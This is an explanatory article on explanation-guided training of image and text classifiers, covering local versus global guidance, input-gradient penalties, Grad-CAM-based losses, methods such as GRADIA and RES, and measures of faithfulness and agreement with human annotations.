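# Local and global explanation guidance: why models are mostly trained on explanations of single predictions, and which attribution methods this uses

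## What is explanation guidance, and what makes it local or global?

Explanation guidance is a family of methods for training machine-learning models on their explanations as well as their answers. Ordinary supervised training adjusts a model until its outputs match labels that people supply. Explanation guidance also computes which parts of the input led to the output, and trains the model to bring this explanation closer to the parts that people consider relevant. For example, if a radiologist has outlined the lesion in a scan, training can penalise the model for basing a cancer diagnosis on pixels outside the outline. The approach is also called explanation-guided learning, explanation regularization or model guidance, and much of the work on it concerns image and text classifiers.

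### Why correct labels are not enough

Waterbirds is a common test dataset made of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. A classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water.

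A rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background would both label every image in that training set correctly, so they have the same prediction loss (the measure of error that training reduces). More images of the same sort would fit both rules too, so they would not make the model any more likely to use the bird. Labels can correct the model only through images that break the pairing, such as a waterbird in a forest, and a training set may contain few of these or none. Without them, which rule the model ends up using depends on which is easier to learn.

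Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used this ambiguity to show what guidance adds. They set two tasks on the same training images: classify the bird, or classify the background. A random 1% of the images also had a box drawn around the bird. Training rewarded evidence inside the box in the bird task and outside it in the background task. On the hardest images, which showed waterbirds on land, an unguided model got 43.4% right in the bird task and 56.6% right in the background task. These figures add up to 100% because any answer that is right for one task is wrong for the other. Guidance raised accuracy to 56.1% in the bird task and 62.8% in the background task. The images and labels did not change, so the boxes must account for the difference. The guided model still misclassified more than four in ten of these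 waterbirds in the bird task, so it had not stopped relying on the background.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word "shortcuts" for rules like this, which score well on the usual benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Researchers also use the word for the feature behind the rule, here the land or the water. Newer training methods have not eliminated shortcuts. Heat maps in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) show that an ordinary classifier still often relied on the background in Waterbirds, and on hair colour in a set of faces where most of the women in the training images were blonde and most of the men were not.

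### What counts as an explanation

To correct a model's reasons, a training procedure needs them expressed as numbers, usually as an attribution. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, define an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of input feature $i$ to the prediction. In a linear model, this contribution is the feature's value times its coefficient. Deep networks have no such simple formula, so researchers have devised many ways to estimate the contributions. For an image, the attributions form a heat map, called an attribution map or saliency map.

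Liu and Avci give the example of a toxic comment classifier that assigned "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" a probability of 0.085. Most of the attribution for the high score fell on the word "gay". This is a local explanation because it explains why the model gave one output for one input. A global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, give decision rules as an example.

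*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) more formally defines an explanation as a simple model that closely approximates a complex one over some region of possible inputs. The explanation is local if that region is a small ball containing everything within a distance $r$ of one input $x^*$, and global if it is the whole region where people intend to use the model. On this view, local and global explanations differ in the size of the region they cover, and some explanations fall between the two. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, point to an intermediate case, explanations of a group of predictions such as all the false positives of one class.

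### The training objective

A survey of the field by Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Going Beyond XAI*, puts most of these methods into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f(X), Y\big) \;+\; \alpha\, L_{\text{exp}}\big(g(f, \langle X, Y\rangle), \hat{M}\big) \;+\; \beta\, \Omega\big(g(f, \langle X, Y\rangle)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\theta$ its adjustable parameters, $X$ the inputs and $Y$ the correct labels. The explainer $g$ is a function that takes the model and the data and returns an explanation. Two especially common explainers are Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's later layers, and attention weights, which some networks use to mix information from different parts of the input. The desired explanation $\hat{M}$ is typically an annotation mask in which a person has marked the relevant pixels or words.

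$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. $L_{\text{exp}}$ is the explanation loss, which grows as the model's explanation departs from $\hat{M}$. $\Omega$ is a regularizer, which penalizes some general property of the explanation and is computed without $\hat{M}$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the explanation loss and the regularizer count relative to the prediction loss, and when both are zero the formula reduces to ordinary training. In the Waterbirds case, the bird rule and the background rule have equal prediction losses, so the difference in their explanation losses determines which has the lower total loss.

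At each training step, the computer makes a prediction, computes the explanation for it, adds up the three terms and calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the total. The explainer must therefore be differentiable, meaning its output changes smoothly enough with the parameters for calculus to apply. Rao and colleagues left out explainers that fail this condition. The extra terms are used only during training, and the finished model needs no masks to make predictions.

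The desired explanation can be rough. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) lists sparse clicks, bounding boxes and saliency annotations among the usual forms. Gao and colleagues also note a mismatch between the two things that $L_{\text{exp}}$ compares, since attributions vary continuously while a mask usually holds only ones and zeros. The same mask can train the model differently depending on the loss. Suppose a mask has a one for every pixel in a box around a bird. A loss that measures the distance between the attribution map and the mask pushes the model to spread its attribution evenly over the whole box, including the patches of water in the corners. A loss that penalises only attribution outside the box lets the model rely on the beak alone.

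### Supervision and regularization

The explanation loss and the regularizer draw on different knowledge. With explanation supervision, somebody specifies what the explanation should contain: these pixels, those words. Explanation regularization specifies only its general character. It might be sparse, with a few features carrying most of the attribution, or smooth, with similar values for neighbouring pixels. It might also be stable, so that a slight change to the input leaves the explanation almost as it was. One stability penalty in Gao and colleagues' survey draws inputs $X'$ from the neighbourhood of a sample $X_i$ and averages the squared distance between the explanations:

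$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{X'}\big[\, \lVert g(f, \langle X_i, Y_i\rangle) - g(f, \langle X', Y_i\rangle) \rVert_2^2 \,\big]$$

Regularizers avoid the cost of human annotation, but they can't solve the bird problem by themselves, since a heat map can be sparse, smooth and stable and still lie entirely on the water. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) divides the field into human-annotated and annotation-free methods. It raises a similar concern that annotation-free methods may end up relying on meaningless regions, and it criticizes human annotation for its cost.

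Some methods fall between supervision and regularization. Some train a model to match the explanations of another, well-trained model. Gao and colleagues classify this as regularization, although it supplies a specific target for every sample, much as a human mask would. Papers also use the terms differently. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) uses "explanation regularization" for training a language model to match human rationales (the words a person marks as supporting an answer), which Gao and colleagues would call supervision.

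### Three meanings of "local" and "global"

A researcher who describes a guidance method as local or global may have any of three properties in mind:

- **The scope of the explanation.** It may account for a single prediction or for the whole model.
- **The scope of the human knowledge.** An outline of a bird applies to one photograph, whereas "ignore this word everywhere" applies to the entire task.
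- **The way training computes the loss.** It may compare every sample's explanation with a target, or condense all the explanations into one summary and compare only that.

Often the three coincide. Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier is a case where they do not. The human knowledge was a single list of identity terms, among them "gay", "lesbian" and "queer", which should carry no weight in any comment. But the loss applies to one comment at a time:

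$$L_{\text{prior}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - t_i)^2$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of the $i$-th word and $t_i$ its target. If the word is on the list, the target is zero. If not, the target is whatever attribution the word already has, so its contribution to the sum vanishes. For "I am gay" the first two words drop out and the loss is the square of the attribution to "gay". The next comment gets a sum of its own. After training, the toxicity probability was 0.141 for "I am gay" and 0.144 for "I am straight". The mean attribution to "gay" over the test set fell from 0.272 to zero, to three decimal places, and accuracy on the original task held steady at about 96%. A rule about the whole task had changed the model's average behaviour, and every step of the enforcement was local.

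Researchers have classified this method in conflicting ways. Gao and colleagues call it global supervision and give a formula that first averages the attributions over all samples and then compares the average with a single target. Liu and Avci's definition contains no such averaging. Joshi and colleagues say the method uses "task-level" rationales, as opposed to "instance-level" ones marked sample by sample, and they apply the same per-sample loss to both. Their label, which describes the human knowledge and not the computation, fits Liu and Avci's equations better.

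The disagreement matters because the two computations correct different errors. Suppose a word has an attribution of 0.5 in one comment and −0.5 in another. The average is zero, so a loss on the average is also zero and training changes nothing. The per-comment losses are 0.25 each, and training reduces both. It therefore makes sense to reserve "local guidance" for methods that correct the explanation of each sample, and "global guidance" for methods that correct one explanation of the whole model, whether that is an average of attributions or a surrogate (a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one). Under these definitions, Liu and Avci's method is local guidance that uses task-wide knowledge.

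Petryk and colleagues' method has the same structure. A person writes a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" once for the entire dataset. CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, turns the phrase into a separate heat map for each training image, and the loss compares the classifier with that image's map. When the researchers used phrases like "nature scene" and "landscape" instead, the classifier learned the background task from the same training set. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher than an unguided model's 72.9%.

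| Method | Explanation covers | Human knowledge covers | Loss applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around birds (Rao and colleagues) | one image | one image | each image |
| One phrase for the task (Petryk and colleagues) | one image | the whole task | each image |
| List of identity terms (Liu and Avci) | one comment | the whole task | each comment |
| Averaged attributions (Gao and colleagues' formula) | the whole dataset | the whole task | the average |

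Corrections made without an explanation loss can also mix the local and global levels. In a 2016 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recount, crowdworkers looked at explanations of ten individual predictions by a text classifier and picked out words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this three times, and the classifier generalised better after each round. Although the workers saw only local explanations, deleting a word affected every document that contained it.

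### Measuring an explanation

An explanation can be good in two senses. It is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and it agrees with the annotations if it matches what a person marked, a property that many papers call plausibility or alignment. For example, if a bird classifier relies on water, a heat map over the water is faithful but disagrees with an annotation that marks the bird. A heat map over the bird would agree with the annotation but misrepresent what the model used. Even specialists can confuse the two properties. Gao and colleagues define faithfulness as being true to the model's reasoning, but in their medical example they judge it by whether the explanation fits the knowledge of human experts, which is agreement.

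Two common measures of faithfulness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of text datasets with human rationales. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation picks out. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

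where $x \setminus r$ is the input with those words deleted. Say a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. If its confidence falls to 40% once the chosen words are gone, comprehensiveness is 0.5, and the words evidently mattered. If the chosen words alone give 85%, sufficiency is 0.05, so they nearly carry the prediction by themselves. A faithful explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Both measures have a weakness. A review with holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, and some of the change in confidence may come from that oddity alone. DeYoung and colleagues report scores for randomly chosen words as a point of reference, and they regard the measurement of faithfulness as an open problem.

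For agreement, the usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU. With $E$ for the words or pixels that the explanation selects and $H$ for those that the human marked,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|E \cap H|}{|E \cup H|}$$

If a person marks five words, the explanation selects six, and four words are in both sets, then IoU is 4/7, or about 0.57. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected passage as a match when its IoU exceeds 0.5. A heat map has no sharp edge, so IoU for images requires a threshold above which a pixel counts as selected. Rao and colleagues also used a score that needs no threshold, the share of positive attribution that falls inside the annotated box.

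One attribution method can match human rationales better than another but be less faithful to the same model. DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of scoring words for a classifier of film reviews, including simple gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word) and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Gradients matched the human rationales better, scoring 0.385 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure of how highly a method ranks the words people marked. LIME was more faithful, with comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.142 (higher is better) and sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.112 (lower is better).

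The distinction matters more under guidance, because the explanation loss directly rewards agreement with annotations. Rao and colleagues found that the loss built from their attribution-share score gave the best results on that score, while a loss that pushed models to fill the whole box gave the best IoU. A gain in agreement therefore shows that training worked as intended, but not that the model now decides differently. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) cautions that correcting an explanation may not improve the model's behaviour if the explanation never captured the model's reasoning. On data with an artificial shortcut, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that losses on attributions raised the plausibility of explanations by up to 14 percentage points on average, and accuracy by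 1.6 points at most.

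## How are models trained on input gradients and Grad-CAM maps?

One way to explain an image classifier is to compute its input gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) used this explanation in training by penalising large gradients on pixels that people had marked as irrelevant. Many later methods apply the same idea to Grad-CAM maps, which score regions of an image instead of single pixels.

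### The input-gradient penalty

Take $N$ training samples with $D$ features each (for an image, its pixels) and $K$ possible classes. The annotations form a grid $B$ of zeros and ones, where $B_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter for sample $n$. Let $\hat{y}_{nk}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss is

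$$L = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(B_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is the explanation loss, which sums the squared gradients on the forbidden pixels. The third penalizes large parameters, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

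The grid $B$ marks what the model should avoid, so it is the reverse of an annotation mask. Rao and colleagues write the same penalty with $1 - M$, where $M$ is a mask of the relevant region. In their survey, Gao and colleagues multiply the gradient by $M$ itself, which, taken literally, would penalise the model for using the right pixels.

Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients on the relevant pixels. They decided against it because these gradients can reasonably be small, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. When a model is already sure of its answer, a slight change to any one pixel barely changes the probability.

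The same effect could let a confident model avoid the penalty while still relying on forbidden pixels. This may be why penalising the logarithms of the probabilities worked best in their tests. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first and $z$ the difference between the two class scores. The gradient of $p$ is the gradient of $z$ multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. For the sum of the two logarithms, the multiplier is $1-2p$, or −0.998, so a forbidden pixel still incurs nearly the full penalty. This penalty vanishes instead at $p = 0.5$, where the multiplier is zero and the model gives both classes equal probability.

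Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner of every image. In the training set, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so the shade alone identified the digit. In the test set, the shades were random. A small network trained without the penalty scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. The same network scored 96% on the test images of ordinary MNIST. Penalising gradients on the squares raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST to the same level.

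People normally choose a weight like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and checking accuracy on held-out data, but here the held-out data may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal in size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Changing it by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger weight overwhelmed the prediction loss and made the model's predictions random.

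In a second experiment, the penalty could determine which of two rules the network learned when both fit the data equally well. The images were 5 × 5 grids of coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without the penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. With a penalty on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead.

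If nobody knows which pixels to forbid, the researchers suggest training a model, forbidding the pixels where its gradients are largest, and training again. Each round produces a model that relies on different pixels, and an expert can then pick the model whose pixels are most relevant to the task. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the baseline accuracy.

Speed was one reason for choosing gradients. The model's parameters change at every training step, so the explanations have to be recomputed each time. On Decoy MNIST, LIME took 1.54 seconds per explanation on a laptop, and an input gradient took 0.000045 seconds.

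### Why pixel gradients are noisy

On photographs, pixel gradients often look like scattered speckles, even when the network classifies well. One cause is the ReLU, a function that many networks apply between layers to turn negative numbers into zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. The space of possible images divides into a huge number of small regions, and the gradient is constant within each region but jumps at the borders. Two photographs that look identical to a person can fall into different regions and have quite different gradients. Gradients can also differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, because the pixels reach the output through different weights and nothing in ordinary training makes their gradients agree.

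An input gradient also describes the effect of changing each pixel on its own, and a change to one pixel hardly matters in practice. A cat's ear is a pattern across hundreds of pixels, so the effect of brightening one of them is little evidence of whether the model used the ear. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients are hard to interpret, and the forbidden features hard to specify, when single features mean little to people.

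Pixel-level maps may also fail to separate one class from another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog with heat maps from guided backpropagation, a modified form of the pixel gradient. The maps for "cat" and "dog" are almost the same. A mask drawn around the cat would be of little use for correcting such a map, because any correction to the evidence for "cat" would also apply to the evidence for "dog".

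### How Grad-CAM builds a map

Grad-CAM uses the internal layers of a convolutional network. The network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each position. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and those in later layers respond to larger ones such as parts of objects. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer because it detects meaningful patterns and keeps some information about where they are. The fully connected layers that often follow lose this information about position.

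Grad-CAM first runs the image through the network and keeps the activation maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of that layer, where $K$ is now the number of maps. It then takes the score $y^c$ of a chosen class $c$, before the network converts scores into probabilities. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how much this score would change if the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of map $k$ increased slightly.

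Grad-CAM averages these gradients over all $Z$ cells of a map to get one weight per map, also called a channel weight:

$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

If every cell of map $k$ rose by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, the score would rise by about $Z\,w_k^c\,\varepsilon$. A filter that detects beaks should therefore have a positive weight for "bird". Averaging over the grid also smooths out some of the sharp variation in individual gradients.

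The heat map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, followed by a ReLU:

$$G^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative values, which mark areas that lower the class score and probably belong to something else in the image. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less accurately.

A Grad-CAM map is as coarse as the activation maps it is computed from, for example 14 × 14 cells in the image network VGG. To lay the map over the photograph, software enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between cell centres with weighted averages of the nearest values. For training, one can either enlarge the map this way or shrink the human mask to the size of the grid.

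### Why Grad-CAM suits training

Every step in computing a Grad-CAM map is differentiable, as explanation guidance requires, except at the isolated points where a ReLU switches on or off. The map also takes less compute than a pixel gradient, because after the usual forward pass, the backward pass goes only as far as the last convolutional layer instead of through the entire network. Each class has its own weights, so a mask around a bird can correct the evidence for "bird" alone.

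Grad-CAM also works on existing networks. Its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), requires a network that averages its last activation maps and feeds the averages straight into the layer that computes the class scores. Other networks have to be rebuilt and retrained to use CAM. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, rebuilding VGG-16 this way raised its classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

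A separate branch of the network can also produce the map, as in the Attention Branch Network. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, argue that this branch adds parameters and therefore needs more data and training time. They also argue that its map explains the prediction less reliably than one from Grad-CAM, which computes its map from the same class score that decides the prediction.

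The coarseness of Grad-CAM maps makes it harder to tell exactly which feature mattered, but it also makes training less sensitive to small annotation errors. On a 224 × 224 image, each cell of a 14 × 14 map covers a 16 × 16 block of pixels. If an annotator's outline is off by five pixels, most cells of the mask stay the same, whereas a pixel-level loss would treat every misplaced pixel as an error.

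### The gradient of a gradient

To reduce the explanation loss, training needs the derivative of that loss with respect to each parameter. The explanation already contains a gradient, so training has to differentiate a second time. Suppose a network with one hidden unit computes $y = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(ux)$, with $ux$ positive. Differentiating $y$ with respect to the input $x$ gives the explanation, $uv$. If the explanation loss is the square of this gradient, $(uv)^2$, then differentiating it with respect to the parameter $u$ gives $2uv^2$, which training uses to update $u$.

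This technique is called double backpropagation. Drucker and Le Cun used it in 1992 to make networks generalise better by shrinking all their input gradients. The penalty of Ross and colleagues also shrinks all input gradients if every pixel is forbidden. Software can do the second differentiation automatically, but it must store the intermediate results of the first backward pass, which takes extra memory and time.

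For Grad-CAM the extra work is smaller. Leaving the ReLU aside, a change in a parameter $\theta$ alters the map in two ways:

$$\frac{\partial G^c}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial w_k^c}{\partial \theta}A^k + w_k^c\,\frac{\partial A^k}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

The second part, the change in the activation maps, needs only ordinary backpropagation. The first part, the change in the channel weights, needs second derivatives, but only for the layers after the last convolutional one. Even these aren't needed in some networks, such as ResNet-50, a widely used image network that averages its last activation maps and passes the averages to a single linear layer. The gradient of a class score with respect to a map is then one of that layer's parameters divided by $Z$, and Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM up to a constant factor.

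### What different losses reward

Once there is a map, training needs a number for how far it is from the mask. Suppose a network has two activation maps in its last convolutional layer, each with four cells, and channel weights of 0.5 and 0.25:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.25\\ 0.5 & 0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

No value is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. The losses below also divide the map by its largest value, which is already 1 here. We assume the bird is in the left column, so the mask has ones on the left and zeros on the right.

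The **L1 loss** averages the absolute differences between map and mask:

$$\tfrac14\big(|1-1| + |0-0.25| + |1-0.5| + |0-0.75|\big) = 0.375$$

The **outside-the-mask penalty** adds up the squared values in the right column. It is the penalty of Ross and colleagues carried over to any attribution map:

$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$$

The **share of attribution inside the mask** divides the total in the left column by the total of the whole map:

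$$\frac{1+0.5}{1+0.25+0.5+0.75} = 0.6$$

A higher share is better, so Rao and colleagues use its negative as a loss, which they call the energy loss. The table compares this map with three others.

| Map (top row / bottom row) | L1 loss | Outside penalty | Share inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example: 1, 0.25 / 0.5, 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| One cell of the bird: 1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
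| The whole left column: 1, 0 / 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole image: 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

Only the L1 loss is lower when the model uses the whole left column than when it uses one cell of the bird, so it suits a close outline better than a loose box. The outside penalty depends only on attribution outside the mask, while the share also improves when attribution inside the mask grows.

The losses also differ in which errors they correct first. In the example, the L1 loss pushes equally hard on every wrong cell. The outside penalty pushes three times as hard on the cell with 0.75 as on the one with 0.25, because the slope of a square is proportional to the value being squared. The share pushes both right-hand cells down equally and, a little less strongly, both left-hand cells up.

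Rao and colleagues also tested a cross-entropy loss that averages $-\log$ of the map's values inside the mask. This loss is about 0.35 for the example and zero for the map that covers the whole image, because values outside the mask don't affect it. A model could therefore minimise it while still relying on both the bird and the water.

### From penalties to complete methods

Some methods use the map without any mask. Guided attention inference, which Li and colleagues published in 2018, uses the map to erase part of the image. In the general formula that Gao and colleagues give for such methods in their survey, the altered image is

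$$X' = X \times (1 - G)$$

where $G$ is the map scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the most important regions go dark. The network then processes the altered image. If it still recognises the class, the map must have missed some of the evidence, and the loss pushes the map to cover more. This can turn a map of a dog's head into a map of the whole dog. With a shortcut in the data, however, the same loss may do harm. Erasing a waterbird leaves the water, which still predicts the label, so the loss would favour a map that includes the water too.

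*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) adapts the loss of Ross and colleagues. It still uses a human mask, but according to Gao and colleagues' survey, it penalises the gradients at the final convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses, instead of those at the pixels. It also weights each class separately so that common classes don't dominate the explanation loss in an unbalanced dataset.

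GRADIA, the method from Gao and colleagues' paper on attention alignment, also addresses which images should get a mask. An annotator looks at the Grad-CAM map for each image in a validation set and judges it reasonable only if the highlighted area contains enough detail to classify the image and nothing irrelevant. The researchers then sort the images into four groups, which they call a reasonability matrix, by whether the map is reasonable and whether the prediction was correct.

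They tried this on the task of telling men from women in photographs, where networks often rely on objects such as sports equipment or kitchenware. Of 750 validation images, the network misclassified 119, and the annotator judged 232 maps unreasonable. In total, 295 images had at least one of these faults, so 176 had a correct prediction but an unreasonable map. Collecting masks only for misclassified images would have missed all 176.

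The annotator drew a mask for each of the 295 images, and the researchers fine-tuned the network with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \sum_{q}\Big(\lambda_q\,L_{\text{pred}}^{(q)} + (1-\lambda_q)\,L_{\text{exp}}^{(q)}\Big)$$

Here $q$ runs over the three groups with a fault, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the prediction loss on the original training set. Each weight $\lambda_q$ lies between 0 and 1. For images with a correct prediction and an unreasonable map, a weight below 0.5 focuses training on the map. GRADIA's explanation loss is the absolute difference between map and mask. The researchers found the squared difference more sensitive to sloppy annotation. It gave high losses near the borders of the mask, where the marked pixels might not belong to the object.

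### Allowing for imprecise masks

GRADIA still treats the mask as the truth. In *RES*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) list three problems with this. People draw boundaries inaccurately. They also stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer, so someone explaining why a picture shows wild nature may outline two wildflowers and leave out a third. Finally, yes-or-no masks don't match continuous heat maps.

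RES lets annotators mark pixels as important (+1) or unimportant (−1) and leave the rest blank (0). If $T_i$ is the grid of marks for image $i$ and $G_i$ the model's map, the explanation loss is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_i \max\big\{0,\; \lVert (\tilde{G}_i - T_i)\odot R_i\rVert - \tau\big\} + d\big(G_i\odot R_i,\; h(T_i)\odot R_i\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two grids cell by cell. The grid $R_i$ is 1 where the annotator made a mark and 0 elsewhere, so blank pixels drop out of both terms and the third wildflower costs the model nothing.

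The first term accounts for the marks being yes-or-no. $\tilde{G}_i$ is the map after a threshold has turned every value into +1 or −1, and $\tau$ is the amount of disagreement that goes unpenalised. At each stage, an algorithm searches for the threshold that agrees with as many marks as possible. In the worked example, suppose an annotator marked the left column of the map as important and the bottom-right cell as unimportant, leaving the top-right cell blank. A threshold of 0.4 puts both left-hand cells on the correct side and leaves only the bottom-right cell wrong. No threshold can satisfy all three marks, because the bottom-right value of 0.75 is higher than the bottom-left value of 0.5, so the network itself has to change. Since a hard threshold has no useful gradient, training replaces it with a steep but smooth curve, the hyperbolic tangent.

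The second term allows for inaccurate boundaries. The function $h$ blurs the marks so that they fade out gradually, and $d$ measures the distance between the blurred marks and the map. One version of RES uses a fixed Gaussian filter for the blur, and the other learns the filter along with the network. A learned filter can adapt to how people draw, but it can also shift the target towards the model's map, so part of any fall in the loss may come from changes in the target rather than in the model.

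Gao and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.001 or 0.01 depending on the dataset and found that the exact value had little effect on the results. With training sets of 100 images, RES's explanations matched human masks better than GRADIA's did, and its accuracy was higher by about one percentage point or less.

### Supervising the map of the wrong class

The methods above that use masks all correct the map of only one class, usually the true class. In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) argue that this is sometimes not enough. Earlier work had shown that people can train a network to produce misleading maps for the true class without losing accuracy, which is called passive fooling.

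The reason lies in how a classifier with two classes decides. Its probabilities depend only on the difference between the two class scores. In the CAM maps that this work uses, the score of a class is, up to a constant, the total of its map. Evidence that appears equally in both maps therefore cancels out. Suppose the map for the correct class is the one from the worked example, and the map for the wrong class has 0.25 and 0.75 in its right column and zeros on the left. The difference is

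$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.25\\ 0.5 & 0.75\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.25\\ 0 & 0.75\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The right column does not affect the decision, but a loss on the first map alone would penalise it. Conversely, a shortcut that is missing from the correct class's map can still affect the decision by lowering the wrong class's score.

Piland and colleagues propose three losses, all based on squared differences. The first compares the human mask with the difference between the correct class's map and the wrong class's map. The second compares the correct class's map with the mask and the wrong class's map with the inverse of the mask. The third also compares the correct class's map with the mask, but it compares the wrong class's map with the inverse of the correct class's map, which gives the network more room to depart from the annotation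 where necessary.

The first two losses raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) from 0.602 to 0.651 on detecting synthetic faces, but none of the three beat ordinary supervision on chest X-rays. The losses apply only to tasks with two classes, and it is less clear what the maps of the wrong classes should look like when there are more.

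### Other attributions and their costs

Training can use any differentiable attribution, and several give finer detail than Grad-CAM but take more computation. The simplest of these is **input times gradient**, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In a piecewise linear network, this is exactly the pixel's linear contribution to the output. It takes one backward pass through the whole network, plus the second differentiation for the loss. Like the plain gradient, it can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Suppose an output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is also zero, even though $x$ is the only reason the output isn't zero.

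**Integrated gradients** fix this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the same example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output. Liu and Avci used this method for their toxicity classifier. A computer has to approximate the integral by evaluating the gradient at several points. With 20 points, each explanation takes 20 backward passes, and training has to differentiate through all of them. Rao and colleagues avoided the extra passes by using $\mathcal{X}$-DNNs, networks without the constant terms that layers usually add. In these networks the gradient stays the same along the line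 from a black image, so a single backward pass gives the exact answer.

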